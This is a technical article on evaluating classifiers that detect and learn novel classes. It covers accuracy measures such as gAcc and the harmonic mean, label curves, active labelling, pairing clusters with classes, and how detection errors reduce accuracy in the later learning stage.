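The harmonic mean can also be computed in more than one way. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) notes that some researchers average the harmonic means of several datasets, while others average the known and novel accuracies across datasets first and then take the harmonic mean. If one dataset gives 90% known and 30% novel and another gives the reverse, the first method yields 45% and the second 60%. *Learning While Inferring* (2026) takes the harmonic mean over individual classes, so a single class at zero brings the score to zero. This is harsh, but useful for a pipeline whose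 detector may miss a class completely.

Tang and colleagues propose generalized accuracy (gAcc) instead. With R known classes for every novel class,

gAcc(α) = (α × R × known accuracy + novel accuracy) / (α × R + 1).

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary overall accuracy for a test with the same number of inputs from each class, and setting it to 0 gives novel-class accuracy alone. The reported score is the average over all values of α from 0 to 1. It changes linearly with each accuracy and doesn't fall to zero when only one of them is zero.

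But gAcc depends on R. System A's accuracies of 90% on known classes and 60% on novel ones give a gAcc of 82% with nine known classes per novel one and 69% with equal numbers. At nine to one, system B scores 73% with only 6% accuracy on novel classes, which is higher than the balanced system C's 72%. Tang and colleagues describe Lazy's score as far smaller than other methods', but at 49.9% it is higher than the scores of five of the 13 earlier methods in their miniImageNet results.

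Zhao and colleagues divide average base accuracy by average novel accuracy, so that 1 means perfect balance. The ratio is easy to read, but accuracies of 90% and 60% give the same ratio, 1.5, as 30% and 20%, and a system can improve its ratio by getting worse on the base classes. Their own improvement was mostly real. On CIFAR-100, the ratio fell from 4.92 for their baseline to 1.40 for a version of their method that did not learn from unlabelled test images, and novel accuracy after the last round rose from 13% to 46%. Those figures imply that average base accuracy fell only from about 76% to 74%, but calculating this requires the novel accuracies as well as the ratio.

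*Learning to Curate What You Generate for Generalizable Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Yin, Na and colleagues, 2026) changes the benchmark instead. It starts CIFAR-100 with five base classes rather than 60 and adds the rest five at a time, so a Lazy model would end at 4.25%. This removes the shortcut but reverses the bias, because a system could forget every base class and lose at most five points. It is also a poor test of a deployed classifier that already knows hundreds of classes and meets a handful of new ones.

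Reporting the groups separately avoids these problems. *MAGIC* (2026), a method for classifying nodes in graphs, reports novel-class accuracy both averaged over the rounds and after the last one. Papers on open-world object detection have reported the groups separately for longer. The tables in *REAL-OW* list mean average precision, the field's usual accuracy score, for previously known classes, newly learned classes and both together. After the first update on one benchmark, OrthogonalDet scored 55.5 on the old classes, 38.5 on the new ones and 47.0 on both together. OWOBJ scored 58.4, 34.4 and 45.7. OrthogonalDet's combined score is slightly higher, but the separate scores show that it learned the new classes better and retained less accuracy on the old ones.

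Separate accuracies for known and novel classes don't give a single ranking of the systems, and often there shouldn't be one, because many systems can trade one accuracy for the other. Adding a constant to the scores of all novel classes makes the classifier choose them more often, which raises novel accuracy and lowers known accuracy. *Class-Incremental Learning with Strong Pre-trained Models* (2022), which uses 800 base classes and 40 novel ones, found that the best settings depend on the balance the user wants. An evaluator can plot known against novel accuracy as the constant varies, then compare systems at the same known accuracy. If a single winner is necessary, the evaluator should decide how to weight the two accuracies before seeing the results. A method's inventors are badly placed to choose the weights. For example, Tang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues each introduced a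 measure together with a method that ranks first on it.

### Finding the cause of a gap

System A's accuracy differs by 30 points between known and novel classes. The known classes had 500 labelled examples each. The table gives invented results for the checks and extra runs that would explain the difference.

| | Known | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline as it ran | 90% | 60% |
| Counting only the eight novel classes that received labels | 90% | 75% |
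| The same eight, with the choice limited to novel classes | | 85% |
| Same update method, 500 labels for every novel class | 89% | 84% |
| New classifier trained on all classes together, 500 labels each | 91% | 88% |

The quickest check is to count the labels each novel class received, because an average of 60% over ten classes could mean that all ten are mediocre or that two are missing. Here, two of the ten received no labels, so the classifier could not predict them and scored zero on both. The other eight average 75%, so half of the gap came from the detector or the label budget rather than the learning method.

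Another possible cause is bias in the head, the final layer that turns features into class scores. Suppose a raccoon photograph scores 2.4 for badger, a known class, and 2.0 for raccoon and 0.5 for wild boar, both novel. The classifier answers badger, but it would answer raccoon if it could choose only among novel classes. *Alleviating Regional Shortcuts for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) measures accuracy on novel inputs both ways and takes the difference as a sign of confusion with the base classes. System A's accuracy is 75% when it chooses among all classes and 85% when it chooses only among novel ones. So for 10% of novel inputs, the right class scored higher than the other novel classes but lower than a known one.

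In FSCIL, most errors are novel classes mistaken for known ones. *SAFA-SNN* (2025) found on CIFAR-100 that models mistake novel classes for base classes much more often than the reverse. In NoveltyTask, too, more than half of the missed novel reviews were attributed to known reviewers. But models can also be biased towards newer classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) describes how training on one group of classes after another biases a model towards the most recent group.

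The limited-choice test overstates the bias somewhat, because choosing among 8 classes is easier than choosing among 98 even for an unbiased head. A stricter test could use BiC, a correction method described by Gupta and colleagues, which uses held-out examples to fit a scale and an offset that adjust the scores of new classes against those of old ones. If this correction closes most of the gap, the features were good enough and the problem was in the head. If it doesn't, inputs from old and new classes probably overlap in the features.

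A shortage of examples can cause both that overlap and a biased head. To control for the shortage, an evaluator can repeat the update with as many labels for each novel class as the known classes had, which raises system A's accuracy on novel classes from 60% to 84%. The extra labels also supply the two missing classes and remove much of the head's bias, so the gains from the different checks are partly the same and can't be added up.

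The control can also run in reverse, by cutting the known classes down to as many examples as the novel ones have. The 2022 open-set study does something similar when it averages only as many images for each base class as a novel class gets, although it picks the most typical ones. This equalizes the head but not the features, which the backbone learned from every base image. Zhao and colleagues found that a network trained only on base classes scatters novel images over the positions of base classes, and that training it to separate the base classes more sharply made the overlap worse.

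Some classes are hard to tell apart however many labels there are. To estimate how much of the accuracy gap this explains, the evaluator trains a new classifier on all classes together, which rules out forgetting. In the example, this classifier reaches 91% on known classes and 88% on novel ones, so three points of the gap probably arise because the novel classes are harder. *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?* (2026) uses joint training as its upper reference point and fine-tuning without protection against forgetting as its lower one.

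Joint training is an upper bound on accuracy only if the novel classes have enough examples. Kim and colleagues trained jointly on CIFAR-100 with the usual five examples per novel class and got 48.1% overall accuracy and 31.8% gAcc, both lower than recent FSCIL methods achieve. They then added three techniques for unbalanced data, which create extra varied examples of the rare classes, correct the softmax for class frequency and adjust the optimizer. Overall accuracy rose to 55.8% and gAcc to 46.8%. These scores imply that novel-class accuracy rose from about 2% to 30% while base accuracy fell from about 79% to 73%. Kim and colleagues offer the improved version as a new upper bound, but "strong baseline" would be a better name because another method could beat it.

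Forgetting can't explain a low score on novel classes after a single update, because the system has only just learned them. It lowers accuracy on known classes, which narrows the gap between known and novel accuracy. To measure forgetting, the evaluator scores known inputs before and after the update, limiting the choice to known classes both times. If that accuracy holds steady while accuracy among all classes falls, the classifier is assigning some known inputs to the new classes and has not forgotten the known ones.

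After several updates, a classifier also forgets novel classes it learned earlier, and a single average over all novel classes hides this. On miniImageNet, Zhao and colleagues found that NC-FSCIL scored 48.1% on its ten novel classes after the second update. It scored 33.0% on the five from the first update, which implies about 63% on the five newest. The low score on the older five comes at least partly from forgetting, because when Tang and colleagues reran the method, it scored 52% on them right after the first update.

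## Measuring what a few labelled examples are worth

System A's accuracy on novel classes rose from 60% to 84% with 500 labels per novel class, but few teams can afford that many. A label curve shows how accurate the system is with fewer. The evaluator runs the update with several different numbers of labels, scores each result on the same test inputs, and plots novel-class accuracy against the number of labels.

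### Two curves for one system

"Number of labels" can mean the labels per novel class used in the update, or all the labels that people supplied, including those for false flags. The table gives an invented example that pairs one update method with each of two detectors that differ in queue precision. The example has ten novel classes and assumes that the novel labels split evenly among them.

| Labels per novel class | Novel-class accuracy | Total labels at 40% queue precision | Total labels at 10% queue precision |
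|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 25 | 100 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 200 |
| 5 | 64% | 125 | 500 |
| 10 | 72% | 250 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 77% | 500 | 2,000 |

The two systems have the same accuracy curve when it is plotted against labels per class, because that curve depends only on the learning method, which they share. The curves differ when plotted against total labels: 500 labels give 77% accuracy with one detector and 64% with the other. Labels per class is therefore the right axis for comparing update methods, and total labels for comparing whole pipelines.

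An even split of labels across the novel classes is unrealistic. With a budget of one label per class, drawn at random from ten equally common classes, an average of 3.5 classes get no label. The accuracy at each budget should cover all the novel classes, including those without labels, and the evaluator should state how many classes received at least one. Each smaller set of labels should also be part of the next larger one, as *Foundation Model Makes Clustering A Better Initialization For Cold-Start Active Learning* (2024) requires for its own budgets. Otherwise accuracy may dip at a larger budget only because the larger set happened to contain worse examples.

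*Active Generalized Category Discovery* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracy at several label totals, which gives a curve. The system learns from photographs of 200 bird species, half of them novel, and chooses which unlabelled photographs people should label. Its accuracy over all species was 50.2% with no extra labels, 59.9% with 300, 69.6% with 900 and 73.6% with 1,500. The first 300 labels added about 3.2 points per hundred, and the last 600 added about 0.7. These totals include labels for species the system already knew.

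### Why one draw is not enough

With one label per class, everything the system learns about raccoons may come from a photograph of a tail. Another draw from the same queue might supply a clear portrait and a much higher score. Suppose that the standard deviation of novel-class accuracy across random draws is 6 points with one label per class, 2.5 with five and 1.5 with ten. The 95% interval for the average of n draws is roughly ±1.96 × standard deviation/√n, so narrowing it to one point either way takes about 138, 24 and 9 draws. (The last figure should be slightly higher, because nine draws give only a rough estimate of the spread.)

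A report might read: "With five labels per class, novel-class accuracy averaged 64.0% over 30 random draws from one queue, with a 95% interval of 63.1% to 64.9%. Three draws scored below 61%." The interval describes the average, and more draws will narrow it. The low-scoring draws matter separately because a team labels its queue only once and could get one as bad.

The interval also depends on whether the evaluator reuses images across tasks. In *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined the usual practice in few-shot image classification of building hundreds of small tasks from one dataset and letting them share images. A typical task has five classes, with five labelled images and 15 test images of each. On a texture dataset with 840 test images, 600 such tasks draw 60,000 images, so each image appears about 71 times on average. A classifier built on CLIP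 features scored 79.6% ± 0.5. When no image could appear twice, which left room for only about eight tasks, the same classifier scored 84.0% ± 4.5.

The narrow interval correctly estimates how much the result would vary if somebody drew new tasks from the same 840 images, which few people ask about. The wide one estimates how much it would vary with new textures. On a dataset of 7.7 million drawings, the interval was wider with image reuse (±0.66) than without it (±0.36), because the evaluators could build far more than 600 tasks without repeating an image.

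Repeated draws from one flagged queue have the same limit. They show how much the choice of photographs matters for these raccoons and boars, but generalising to other animals also requires varying which classes the test holds out.

Comparing two systems on the same draws narrows the interval for their difference, as it does with class splits. For one pair of methods on traffic-sign images, Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between their scores on the same tasks. If the two methods' scores vary by equal amounts, this makes the interval 43% narrower than it would be with separate draws. When images were not reused, checking whether the intervals overlapped separated 57 of 135 pairs of methods, and comparing scores task by task separated 94. In one case, the usual practice and the task-by-task comparison found different significant winners.

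They also found that 15 test images per class is a poor choice when images are scarce. The intervals were narrowest with one test image per class for tasks with one labelled example per class, about five for tasks with five, and about seven for tasks with ten, because using fewer images in each task leaves enough for more tasks. This doesn't apply to an evaluator who has a large separate test set and redraws only the labelled examples.

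### Learning one image at a time after deployment

The system of Kaymak and colleagues makes repeated draws cheap, because learning from a label only changes an average. Before deployment, the system takes features from a frozen DINOv2 backbone and computes the mean feature list of each known class and a single covariance matrix, which describes how features vary around the class means. All classes share this matrix, including those that arrive later. The system compares an image with a class by Mahalanobis distance:

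distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z is the image's feature list, μ the class mean and Σ the shared covariance matrix. The detector in the main version subtracts the image's distance from the initial training data as a whole. It flags the image if the result is too large for every class that the system has learned well, or if the image is near a class that is still emerging.

When a person supplies a novel class name, the system updates only that class's mean:

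μ ← (nμ + z)/(n + 1),

where n is the number of images it has already averaged. The tenth labelled raccoon moves the raccoon mean a tenth of the way towards its own features, and the fiftieth moves it a fiftieth of the way, so the value of each label shrinks quickly.

Kaymak and colleagues tested this on three image collections, with 50 post-deployment inputs from every class. The table gives overall accuracy in percent when classes arrived in random order.

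| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their system | 96.74 | 85.28 | 81.70 | 87.91 |
| Same kind of classifier, trained on all classes together | 97.03 | 85.73 | 81.89 | 88.22 |
| Joint fine-tuning of the backbone | 93.22 | 89.74 | 85.90 | 89.62 |
| Best rival on average (MIR), with perfect detection | 95.59 | 81.19 | 80.64 | 85.81 |

They treat joint fine-tuning, which trains the backbone on all classes at once, as the upper bound, and their system comes within 1.7 points of it on average. The average gap is this small partly because their system led by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning suffered from having 4,500 images of each known class and only 50 of each novel one. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, their system trailed by more than four points.

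The more useful comparison is with the same kind of classifier trained on all classes together, where the gap is only 0.3 points. The detector's F-score for novel inputs averaged 79%, with similar precision and recall, so it missed about a fifth of them. Those missing labels lowered accuracy only slightly, probably because a mean of 40 images is nearly as good as a mean of 50.

The same reasoning explains why the system loses only 0.36 points of accuracy when a class stops counting as emerging after 30 updates instead of 50. Requests fall by 26%, less than the 40% cut in the update limit, presumably because missed images keep many classes from reaching 50 updates and false flags continue to trigger requests. Kaymak and colleagues tried stopping points from 10 to 50, and accuracy on novel classes rose with more updates. They did not try one or five, so their results don't show how steeply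 accuracy rises over the first few updates.

Sharing the covariance matrix matters for the same reason. When each new class had its own matrix, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 85.28% to 82.90%. A backbone of this size produces 768 features, so a covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, and 50 images are far too few to estimate them. The shared matrix is estimated from thousands of images of known classes, and it works as long as the new classes vary in roughly the same ways as the known ones.

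Because the rival methods had perfect detection, each learned from all 50 images of every novel class with no false flags. A real detector can't reach that point on the label curve. Most of the rivals also stored 1,000 or 5,000 old images to prevent forgetting, while the new system stored none. When novel classes arrived in groups instead of at random, the best rival's average fell to 81.9%, while the new system stayed at 87.4%. Much of this advantage probably comes from using a simple classifier on strong frozen features. Comparing the system with a rival that stored class means but left out the new detection method would have tested that.

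With precision near 79%, about one label request in five was a false flag, and the system learns nothing from those labels. Ignoring them does little harm to the class mean, which already averages at least 450 images. But each false flag is also evidence that the threshold is too strict, and the system doesn't adjust it.

### Choosing which inputs to label

A team that can label only part of the queue can pick inputs at random, pick those the classifier is most uncertain about, or cluster the inputs by their features and label one from each cluster.

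*Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models* (Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues, 2024) compared these choices using a frozen DINOv2 backbone and a small classifier. The experiments started with no labels and added an average of one per class in each round. On CIFAR-100, choosing the first round at random gave 48.0% accuracy, while splitting the images into 100 clusters and labelling the one nearest each centre gave 72.4%. When the images in every later round were chosen at random, the benefit of the clustered start shrank to 3.7 points at four labels per class and 0.4 points at eight.

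Labelling the most uncertain inputs can produce a less accurate classifier than labelling random ones. After a random first round, a second round of random labels brought accuracy to 64.5%, while a second round chosen by entropy brought it to about 58%. Entropy is highest when a classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes. The most uncertain images tend to resemble one another, so their labels are largely redundant. When Gupte and colleagues clustered the 5,000 most uncertain images and labelled one per cluster, accuracy rose to about 75%.

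The paper's own method chooses its first images by clustering, then adds uncertain images from different clusters. It reached 87.7% accuracy with four labels per class, while random labelling needed eight to reach 86.1%. Comparing the labels needed for similar accuracy shows the saving in labels, which is easier to weigh against an annotator's wages than a difference in accuracy. The experiments used five random seeds and compared methods with paired tests. The printed formula divides by five where a sample estimate of the spread should divide by four, so differences reach significance a little too easily.

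Those experiments began with no known classes. Ma and colleagues studied a case closer to the accommodation stage, in which some images of the known classes already have labels. They used no separate detector and chose 500 images from the whole unlabelled pool. The table shows their CIFAR-100 results, averaged over three runs.

| Choice of 500 images | Share that belonged to novel classes | Novel-class accuracy |
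|---|---|---|
| No labels | | 56.8% |
| Random | 52% | 60.0% |
| Highest entropy | 44% | 55.2% |
| Smallest gap between the two most probable classes | 63% | 62.6% |
| Their method | 71% | 66.8% |

Using entropy to choose which examples to label left novel-class accuracy slightly lower than adding no labels, although it raised known-class accuracy from 68.5% to 73.9%. The paper's method spreads its labels evenly across the classes the system has provisionally grouped as novel. It labels examples the system is confident about until the groups stabilise, then uncertain ones.

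Labelling a higher share of novel images doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on novel classes. On a collection of car models, 64% of the images selected by entropy were novel, compared with 57% of those selected at random, but entropy selection produced lower novel-class accuracy (31.4% against 35.1%). The images it selected covered only 85% of the novel classes, compared with 93% for random selection.

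*CONCLAD* is a useful case because its budget is tiny and it concentrates on the border between known and novel. Rios, Ndiour and colleagues (2024), in *CONCLAD*, let people label 0.625% or 1.25% of the unlabelled pool in their main tests, which would be about 63 or 125 of the 10,000 inputs in the detection example. The system spends its first labels on inputs that look unlike every known class, and uses them to build a rough model of each novel class. It then scores every input by a ratio:

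score = distance from the nearest known class ÷ distance from the most likely novel class.

Inputs with the highest scores are probably novel, and those with low scores are probably known. The system automatically gives the top 20% of inputs above its threshold the names it predicts for them, while people label the ambiguous inputs near the threshold. The system then updates its models and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

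Rios and colleagues also replaced parts of the method to see how much each one mattered. Averaged over four datasets, AUROC fell by 2.4 points when people labelled the highest-scoring inputs instead of the ambiguous ones, and by 3.9 points when they labelled inputs at random. It fell by 16.8 points when the system could not assign any labels itself. The choice of which inputs people labelled therefore mattered much less than letting the system assign labels itself. On one dataset, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, labelling the highest-scoring inputs worked slightly better than labelling the ambiguous ones.

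These scores measure how well the system separates novel inputs from known ones. They don't show which labels best teach it to tell raccoons from boars, and the two aims can conflict. Ambiguous inputs help to place the threshold and may include a class like class B that the detector partly misses, but many will be known animals, such as odd-looking badgers. A third of each pool came from novel classes, so few labels were wasted. At a prevalence of 0.4%, the same strategy could easily use all its labels on known animals.

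When some classes are rare, another useful measure is the number of labels needed to find every class at least once. *Novelty detection with Active Class-Incremental Learning on Long-tailed datasets* (Lievense, 2024) used several detectors together to choose which images to label from collections where a few classes are common and many are rare. The method needed 59.1% fewer labels than random choice to find every class in a collection of scenes, and 57.6% fewer in a version of ImageNet. In a collection of plant species, it needed 23% fewer to find 99% of the classes.

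### Scoring with no labels at all

At zero labels, the evaluator first has to decide which true class each cluster of flagged inputs stands for. The usual choice is the pairing of clusters with classes that makes the most inputs correct:

accuracy = (1/N) × the largest possible number of inputs whose cluster is paired with their true class,

where N is the number of inputs and each cluster may stand for only one class. Ten clusters allow 3.6 million pairings, but a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

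Suppose the system sorts 60 raccoons and 40 boars into three clusters.

| | Raccoons | Boars |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 35 | 5 |
| Cluster 2 | 25 | 3 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 32 |

The best pairing matches cluster 1 to raccoon and cluster 3 to boar, for an accuracy of 67%. No class is left for cluster 2, so all its photographs count as errors. Naming each cluster after its most common animal would give 92%, but a system could then score 100% by putting every photograph in its own cluster.

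Pairing clusters with classes uses the test labels, which inflates scores on small test sets. With ten inputs, five from each of two classes, random assignment to two clusters would score 62% on average, because the evaluator keeps the better of the two pairings. Fixing the pairing on one half of the data and scoring the other half removes this inflation.

Somebody also has to name the clusters before the system can return "raccoon", so a pipeline whose users need names can't really operate at zero labels. *PANDAS* (2024), a method for finding new kinds of object in images, explores having a vision-language model supply the names. According to the survey *Category Discovery*, most category discovery methods are tested on the same unlabelled inputs they trained on, which is another problem for comparisons along the curve. Ma and colleagues used separate test images because their system obtains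 labels for some of its training images.

Known classes complicate the pairing. Earlier work on discovery split the test inputs into known and novel ones and paired clusters with classes separately for each group. *Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) points out that this can use the same cluster twice. If badger were a known class and raccoon a novel one, a system that put every badger and every raccoon into one cluster would score 100% on both groups, because the cluster would be paired with badger in one and raccoon in the other. Using a single pairing for all the inputs prevents this, and *PACO* (2026), a method for discovering categories in a stream, does so for its main results.

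But using one pairing for everything can also mislead, as *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows. Many recent systems have one output for each known class, trained on labels, and spare outputs for novel ones. Suppose such a system knows badgers but not raccoons. It labels 7 badgers correctly and puts 44 in a spare output, while it labels 46 raccoons as badgers and puts 5 in the spare output. It has 12 inputs right, but the Hungarian algorithm will pair the "badger" output with raccoons and the spare output with badgers, and so count 90 as right.

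On a collection of pressed plants from 683 species, one system's novel-class accuracy was 38.3% with a single pairing of all outputs with classes, and 12.6% when Wang and colleagues kept the known outputs fixed and paired only the spare ones. The system's rank fell from second of seven to last. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, the two scores were identical for all seven systems, so the discrepancy seems to arise where novel classes closely resemble known ones. If the numbers of spare outputs and novel classes differ, the evaluator adds empty ones to the smaller group.

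*No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (2023) recommends relying on overall accuracy because the known and novel figures depend on how clusters are paired with classes. For a deployed classifier it makes more sense to fix the pairing, since overall accuracy hides how much the system has learned. If badgers are a known class and the classifier flags one as novel, that should count as an error even if the matching algorithm could pair it with the correct class.

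### The Open-World Metric

Jafarzadeh and colleagues avoid the pairing step with a score that combines ordinary accuracy for known inputs with B3, their clustering measure, for novel ones. The Open-World Metric (OWM) is

OWM = (N_KK × accuracy + N_UU × B3) ÷ (N_KK + N_KU + N_UK + N_UU).

K means known and U means unknown. The first letter in each subscript is the truth and the second is the detector's answer, so N_UK is the number of novel inputs that the system accepted as known. Accuracy covers only the known inputs that the system accepted, and B3 covers only the novel inputs that it flagged. Detection errors of both kinds add nothing to the score but still count in the denominator.

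The selective camera system from the first example accepted 860 of 900 known animals and flagged 80 of 100 novel ones. If it named 95% of the accepted animals correctly and its clusters had a B3 of 0.67, its OWM would be (860 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.67)/1,000, or 0.87. A system that never flagged anything and named 95% of known animals correctly would score 0.855. With equal numbers of known and novel inputs and the same success rates, the selective system would score 0.72 and the other 0.475. OWM is therefore as sensitive to prevalence as overall accuracy is, and Jafarzadeh and colleagues tested it only with equal numbers of known and novel inputs.

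The number of novel classes also changes the score, even for a system that learns nothing. A detector that puts every novel input into one "unknown" group gets a B3 of 0.33 with five equally common classes and 0.04 with 50. This could explain most of the drop in the runs without adaptation, from 0.48 with five novel classes to 0.33 with 50.

B3 also ignores names. A system that learned from labels but called every raccoon a boar and every boar a raccoon would have perfect clusters, so a label curve drawn in OWM would not show the mistake. B3 also leaves out known animals that end up in the clusters, because it covers only novel inputs. A cluster of 30 raccoons and 30 badgers wrongly flagged as novel counts as pure, although a classifier trained on it would learn a class that is half badger.

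## Tracing how detection errors damage the second stage

If half the examples in a cluster meant to represent another species are badgers, a classifier trained on that cluster will make mistakes that come from the detector. The classifier's accuracy on novel classes doesn't show where the mistakes came from, because a weak learning method can produce the same score from clean labels. An evaluator can look for the cause by working out how each type of detection error changes the labels used in the update, or by replacing the detector or the learner with a perfect one and measuring how much the score rises.

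### What detection errors do to the labels

Each raccoon that the detector misses is a lost training example. The detector tends to miss the raccoons that look most like known animals, so the labelled ones are a biased sample of easy cases.

On the badger-fox line, badgers average 0, foxes average 2, and a detector with τ set to 3 flags anything more than 3 away from both averages. Suppose raccoons follow a bell curve centred on −3 with a standard deviation of 1. The detector catches only the half below −3, which averages about −3.8. A classifier that stores class averages and picks the nearest one will then put the border between badger and raccoon at −1.9 instead of −1.5. It will misclassify 13.6% of raccoons as badgers, compared with 6.7% if it had learned from a random sample of raccoons. More labels from the same queue won't help, because the average of the raccoons in it will still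 be about −3.8.

Experiments give some support to the idea that classifiers learn less from easy cases. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Continual Open-World Learning*, Rios, Sydir and colleagues (2024) tested rules for choosing which images people label. They used five image collections, and each unlabelled pool held two images of old classes for every image of a new one. Average accuracy was 60.1% when people labelled the images that looked most novel, 62.8% when they labelled random images, and 65.2% when they labelled an even mix of the most novel-looking images and ambiguous ones. On satellite images the three figures were 82.7%, 92.5% and 94.3%. The most novel-looking images may instead have given worse results because they came from fewer classes. The ranking is also uncertain, because in the same group's CONCLAD tests the most novel-looking inputs gave better results than random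 ones, although those tests scored detection and not classification.

False flags harm the second stage by using up the label budget. If the team can label the whole queue, false flags waste its time but don't lower accuracy on the novel classes.

The update learns from wrong labels, so they do more damage than missing ones. People occasionally mislabel a photograph, but a system that labels its own inputs gives a wrong label to every known input it flags as new. In the *incDFM* tests by Rios, Ahuja and colleagues, one new class arrives at a time, and the system gives every flagged image the next unused class number. The queue in the running example holds 480 known inputs, 270 inputs from new class A and 50 from new class B. This rule would put all 800 in one class, 60% of which would be known inputs.

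incDFM tries to prevent this by flagging a few images at a time. For each old class, it stores the main directions in which the class's features vary, then measures the error in reconstructing a new image's features from them. It flags only the images with the largest errors for every old class and fits a provisional new class to them. It then scores the remaining images by a ratio like CONCLAD's and flags the next few. On CIFAR-10, two rounds improved detection by 22% over a single threshold, and ten rounds improved it by up to 39%.

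Adding automatic labels can also lower accuracy. In the 2024 study by Rios and colleagues, accuracy was 62.8% with only human labels on randomly chosen images. It fell to 60.3% when the system also labelled the images with the lowest entropy, those on which the classifier was most confident, but rose to 70.2% when the system instead chose images using the paper's own score, a ratio like incDFM's. The effect of entropy-based labels varied between datasets, lowering accuracy from 73.1% to 64.6% on images from ImageNet-21K but raising it from 41.7% to 46.1% on plants. Evaluators should therefore count wrong automatic labels directly, since accuracy alone can hide them.

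The most complete failure occurs when the detector never flags a class, because the system then never learns it. Gummadi and colleagues ran a test that alternates between detection and learning, in which a system that confidently flags an image as novel receives more images of the same class. They started with four classes of clothing images from FashionMNIST and introduced three more. Their system, SHELS, found all three, but a system based on Mahalanobis distance missed two and so never received training images for them. Gummadi and colleagues attribute the misses to features that these garments share with the known ones. The final accuracies don't isolate the effect of the misses, however, because the Mahalanobis system was also the weaker learner. On handwritten digits, it found every novel class and still did worse than SHELS.

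### From a queue to an accuracy

The label curve turns these effects into numbers. If class c received n labels, its accuracy in the accommodation stage is

accuracy on class c = g(n),

where g is the label curve. An invented curve makes the calculation concrete:

g(n) = 90% × n / (n + 5).

It gives zero accuracy for a class with no labels, 45% for a class with five, and never more than 90%.

Suppose the team draws 200 random inputs to label from the queue of 800. On average, 120 belong to known classes, 67.5 to A, and 12.5 to B. A perfect detector would have queued only the 300 inputs from A and the 100 from B, so 200 random inputs would have included an average of 150 from A and 50 from B. The table includes the case in which novel inputs are a tenth as common. There the real queue holds 498 inputs from known classes, 27 from A, and 5 from B. The perfect queue holds only 40 inputs, which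 the team can label in full.

| | Labels, real detector | Labels, perfect detector | Accuracy, real detector | Accuracy, perfect detector | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, 4% novel | 67.5 | 150 | 84% | 87% | 3 |
| Class B, 4% novel | 12.5 | 50 | 64% | 82% | 18 |
| Class A, 0.4% novel | 10.2 | 30 | 60% | 77% | 17 |
| Class B, 0.4% novel | 1.9 | 10 | 25% | 60% | 35 |

At the higher prevalence, A loses more than half of its labels but only three points of accuracy, because its learning curve is nearly flat by then. B loses 18 points. The average loss over all novel inputs is about seven points, since three-quarters of them are from A, but this figure describes neither class well. B's label count also varies with the draw, usually between 7 and 18, which corresponds to accuracies from 53% to 70%.

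These losses depend on the invented curve. If a class needed one label instead of five to reach half its maximum accuracy, B would lose 5 points at the higher prevalence instead of 18. A strong backbone can therefore hide a poor detector, so an evaluator who changes the backbone should repeat the calculation.

At the lower prevalence, the average of 1.9 labels for B conceals a chance of total failure. A random draw of 200 from the 530 inputs misses all five from B with probability

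(330/530) × (329/529) × (328/528) × (327/527) × (326/526) = 0.093,

so in about 9% of draws the updated classifier has no class B. In another 28% it has one example. Averaging the accuracy over all possible draws gives 23%, slightly less than the 25% in the table, because the curve is steepest near zero and an unlucky draw costs more than a lucky one gains.

The same arithmetic separates the harm done by false flags from the harm done by misses. For B at the higher prevalence, a detector with no false flags but the same misses would have a queue of 320, which would yield about 31 labels and an accuracy of 77.6%. A detector with no misses but the same false flags would have a queue of 880, which would yield about 23 labels and 73.8%. Removing the false flags therefore gains 13.3 points, and removing the misses gains 9.5. Removing both gains only 17.5 points, not 22.8, because the curve flattens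 as labels accumulate. (Oddly, class A does best with the detector that still misses inputs but makes no false flags. It gets 169 labels, more than the 150 from a perfect detector, because the missed inputs from B leave more of the budget for A.)

Many systems keep the detector running after the update so that they can catch the next novel class. An input from a newly learned class can then fail in a second way, if the detector rejects it as novel again. If r is the share of the class's inputs that the detector rejects,

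accuracy on class c = (1 − r) × g(n).

If the detector still rejects 5% of A and 30% of B, accuracy falls from 84% to 80% on A and from 64% to 45% on B. A class that the detector had trouble flagging can easily have both low classification accuracy and a high rejection rate, since its few labels also leave the detector with a poor estimate of where the class lies. Under Kaymak and colleagues' rule, which keeps flagging a class until it has 30 labels, the rejection rate r would be close to 1 for B, and the system would hardly ever return its name.

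The product is exact only if g is the accuracy on the inputs the detector accepts. If an evaluator measures g on all inputs, the product will probably be too low, because the inputs a detector rejects tend to be ones the classifier would have got wrong.

### Replacing one stage with a perfect one

A label curve has to be measured separately, and it leaves out effects such as the off-centre average of the easy raccoons. An oracle test measures the damage directly by replacing a real component of the pipeline with a simulated perfect one. A full set has four runs, one for each pairing of a real or perfect detector with a real or ideal learner.

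The ideal learner here reaches the curve's maximum accuracy of 90% on any class with at least one label. For class B at the lower prevalence, the invented curve then gives these accuracies, averaged over draws.

| | Real learner | Ideal learner |
|---|---|---|
| Real detector | 23% | 82% |
| Perfect detector | 60% | 90% |

Replacing only the detector with a perfect one raises accuracy by 37 points, and replacing only the learner with an ideal one raises it by 59. These gains add up to 96 points, much more than the 67 that separate the worst run from the best, because both changes make up for the same shortage of labels, the detector by supplying more and the learner by needing fewer.

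The loss attributed to the detector therefore depends on which component is fixed first. If the detector is fixed first, it accounts for 37 points and the learner for the remaining 30. If the learner is fixed first, it accounts for 59 points and the detector for 8. Both splits are correct, because better detection would add 37 points to the current pipeline but only 8 once the learner needed just one label. A report that gives a single figure for "loss due to detection" should state which learner it used.

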